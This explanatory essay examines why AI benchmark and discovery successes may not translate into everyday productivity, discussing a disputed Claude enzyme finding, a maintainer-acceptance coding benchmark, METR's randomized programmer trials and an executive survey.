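A reliable way to check answers makes a big difference to what a model can achieve. Suppose a model solves a hard problem in one attempt out of 1,000. If a computer can check each attempt quickly, 3,000 attempts give a 95% chance of at least one correct solution, and the computer will identify it. If checking each attempt takes an expert a month, the same 3,000 attempts are nearly useless for making a discovery, even though the model is just as able.

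Checkable answers also suit reinforcement learning, so mathematics and coding benefit in two ways. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* acknowledges that most discoveries with AI so far have come from areas where verification is relatively fast.

The discoveries are still real. A search through random proofs would never have reached the Riemann hypothesis, so the model must be good at choosing what to try. The results are weaker evidence about work that has no such checker, such as running a project or deciding which medical study to fund. Understanding AI suggests that models might be able to solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

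Companies also announce their successes and rarely list their failures. The $100,000 for HAWK is the cost of one attack that worked. Estimating the average cost of a discovery would also require knowing how many other schemes the model attacked without success, which Anthropic has not published.

### The disputed enzyme system

In biology, a computer can find a promising pattern in a day, but learning what the pattern means may take laboratory work. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had found a new enzyme system in the DNA of viruses. The system resembles CRISPR, a microbial defence that scientists have adapted to edit genes.

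Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* reports that Anthropic's biologists asked Claude to search a huge database for interesting new reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. About 950 agents worked for 21 hours, collected 3,500 of these enzymes and narrowed them down to the 20 most interesting. One agent noticed an unusual repeating pattern of DNA next to the gene for one of them. Anthropic estimated that such an analysis can take an experienced scientist weeks or months.

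Researchers already knew of the enzyme. The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system* reports Anthropic's narrower claim that Claude appeared to be the first to recognise the system around it, including the repeating DNA and another protein, whose function is unknown.

Days later, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who had recently finished a doctorate at the University of Copenhagen, said that his unpublished research, for which he had used Claude extensively, described "essentially the same finding". Mestre did not allege deliberate copying, and told CNN he thought it more likely that Anthropic's search had involved more human guidance than the company suggested. Anthropic had said that its scientists gave "only high-level direction". According to The New York Times, Anthropic said that it does not train Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team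 cannot read them.

Each explanation would imply something different about Claude's ability. If Claude found the system independently, Mestre's priority doesn't diminish its ability, just as a mathematician who rediscovers a theorem has still proved it. If Mestre's work reached the model, the discovery would be a case of contamination outside a test. If Anthropic's scientists pointed the agents towards the right region, the scientists deserve some of the credit. Records of the prompts and the agents' work could help to show whether they did.

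Scientists also disagree about how important the discovery is. Feng Zhang, a pioneer of CRISPR gene editing, called it "genuinely intriguing". Aaron Engelhart, a geneticist at the University of Minnesota, said the results were interesting but did not demonstrate gene editing or explain what the system does. Until somebody finds out what it does, the discovery is good evidence that AI can search biological data quickly, but much weaker evidence that it can make important discoveries in that data.

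### Code that a project would accept

Most people who use AI want ordinary work done, and the standard for such work is whether somebody accepts it. FrontierCode 2.0, which the coding company Cognition launched in October 2026, grades AI-written software changes on whether a project's maintainer, who decides what goes into the code, would accept them. Claude Fable 5.2 had the best score, 49.1%, in a comparison that Anthropic published in November.

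This is still a test, but it is stricter than SWE-bench Verified because a maintainer can reject working code that is hard to read or repeats something the project already contains. The lower score therefore doesn't show that models have got worse. It also doesn't show that half of their work is useless, because a maintainer can ask for corrections and test makers choose how hard the tasks are.

The time a programmer saves at such a success rate depends on how long the code takes to review. Suppose a change takes an hour to write by hand. The programmer lets a model write it, spends 15 minutes reviewing the result, and starts again by hand if it is unacceptable. With a success rate of 49%, the average change takes about 46 minutes, a saving of nearly a quarter. If the review takes half an hour, the average rises to just over an hour, and the model saves no time.

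### Do programmers work faster with AI?

METR tested this directly in early 2025. It recruited 16 experienced programmers who had contributed to large open-source projects for an average of five years. The programmers listed 246 real tasks from those projects, such as fixing bugs and adding features. For each task, METR decided at random whether the programmer could use AI. When AI was allowed, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

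Before starting, the programmers expected AI to cut the time they needed by 24%. Instead, tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a 95% range of 2% to 39%. Afterward, the programmers still believed AI had cut their time by 20%.

Random assignment makes this strong evidence about the people and tools METR studied. But there were only 16 programmers, and they knew their projects so well that a model could add little. The tools are also several generations old. How badly the programmers judged their own speed may be the more lasting finding, and it adds to the doubts about the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported.

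METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 programmers, ten of whom had taken part in the first. Those ten finished tasks about 18% faster with AI, with a range from 38% faster to 9% slower. The new recruits were about 4% faster, with a range from 15% faster to 9% slower, so both ranges include the possibility of no effect.

METR doubts even these figures, because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to join the trial. Of those who joined, between 30% and 50% told METR that they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. AI probably helps most on such tasks, so the trial likely underestimated the benefit. The programmers' reluctance suggests that they value the tools, though this may be because the tools make work less tiring rather than faster.

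### Nine in ten executives saw no effect

Ivan Yotzov and colleagues surveyed almost 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia for *Firm Data on AI* (2026). About 70% of the firms used AI, yet around nine in ten executives said it had made no difference to their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. The executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% and reduce employment by 0.7% over the next three years.

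The survey records executives' impressions, and an executive may not notice a small change or know what caused it. It also covers years when most available models were far weaker than those of late 2026. Its results are still hard to reconcile with the idea that rapid gains on benchmarks bring equally rapid gains to business. The gap has three main possible explanations.

*The gains are only apparent.* If models have mostly learned to do well on tests, there is no reason to expect better results elsewhere. The first METR trial fits this explanation, because programmers got slower with models that already had impressive scores on coding benchmarks. But the explanation cannot account for the proofs and algorithms of 2026, and re-tests suggest that most of the measured gain in mathematics is real. The explanation is more plausible in fields such as management, where answers are hard to check.

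*Adoption is slow.* The executives in the survey who used AI averaged only 1.5 hours a week with it. Even if AI doubled what they got done in those hours, their output over a 40-hour week would rise by less than 4%. Firms also have to change how they divide up and check work before speeding up one step makes the whole process faster. This explanation fits the survey best, although the 1.5-hour average is for executives, and some of their employees may use AI much more.

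*Many tasks were already done well enough.* Suppose an older model writes an acceptable reply to 95 of every 100 customer questions, and a newer one to 99. The newer model makes only a fifth as many errors, which is a large improvement in ability, but 95 customers would have been satisfied anyway. An improvement of the same size might be worth far more on a problem that the older model could never solve. Gains in ability would then bring diminishing returns in the value of ordinary work, even if returns in ability itself were not diminishing. So even if sceptics are right that each new model brings less benefit to most users, it doesn't follow that progress in AI has slowed.

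Experiments could distinguish the three explanations. A firm could randomly give some employees an older model and others a newer one, without telling them which. Because everybody would have AI, the firm would avoid the refusals that spoiled METR's second trial. It would also need to record in advance which kinds of task the older model did well. If the gains are only apparent, the newer model will make no difference even on tasks the older one did badly. If the older model was good enough for most purposes, the newer one will help on those tasks and hardly at all on the rest.

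To test whether slow adoption is limiting the gains from AI, researchers would have to keep the model fixed and give firms time to reorganise their work around it. If the gains grow over a year with no change in the model, slow adoption was limiting them. METR's trials compared work with and without AI over a short period, and the executive survey did not separate the effect of better models from that of wider use, so neither can show how much a better model adds.
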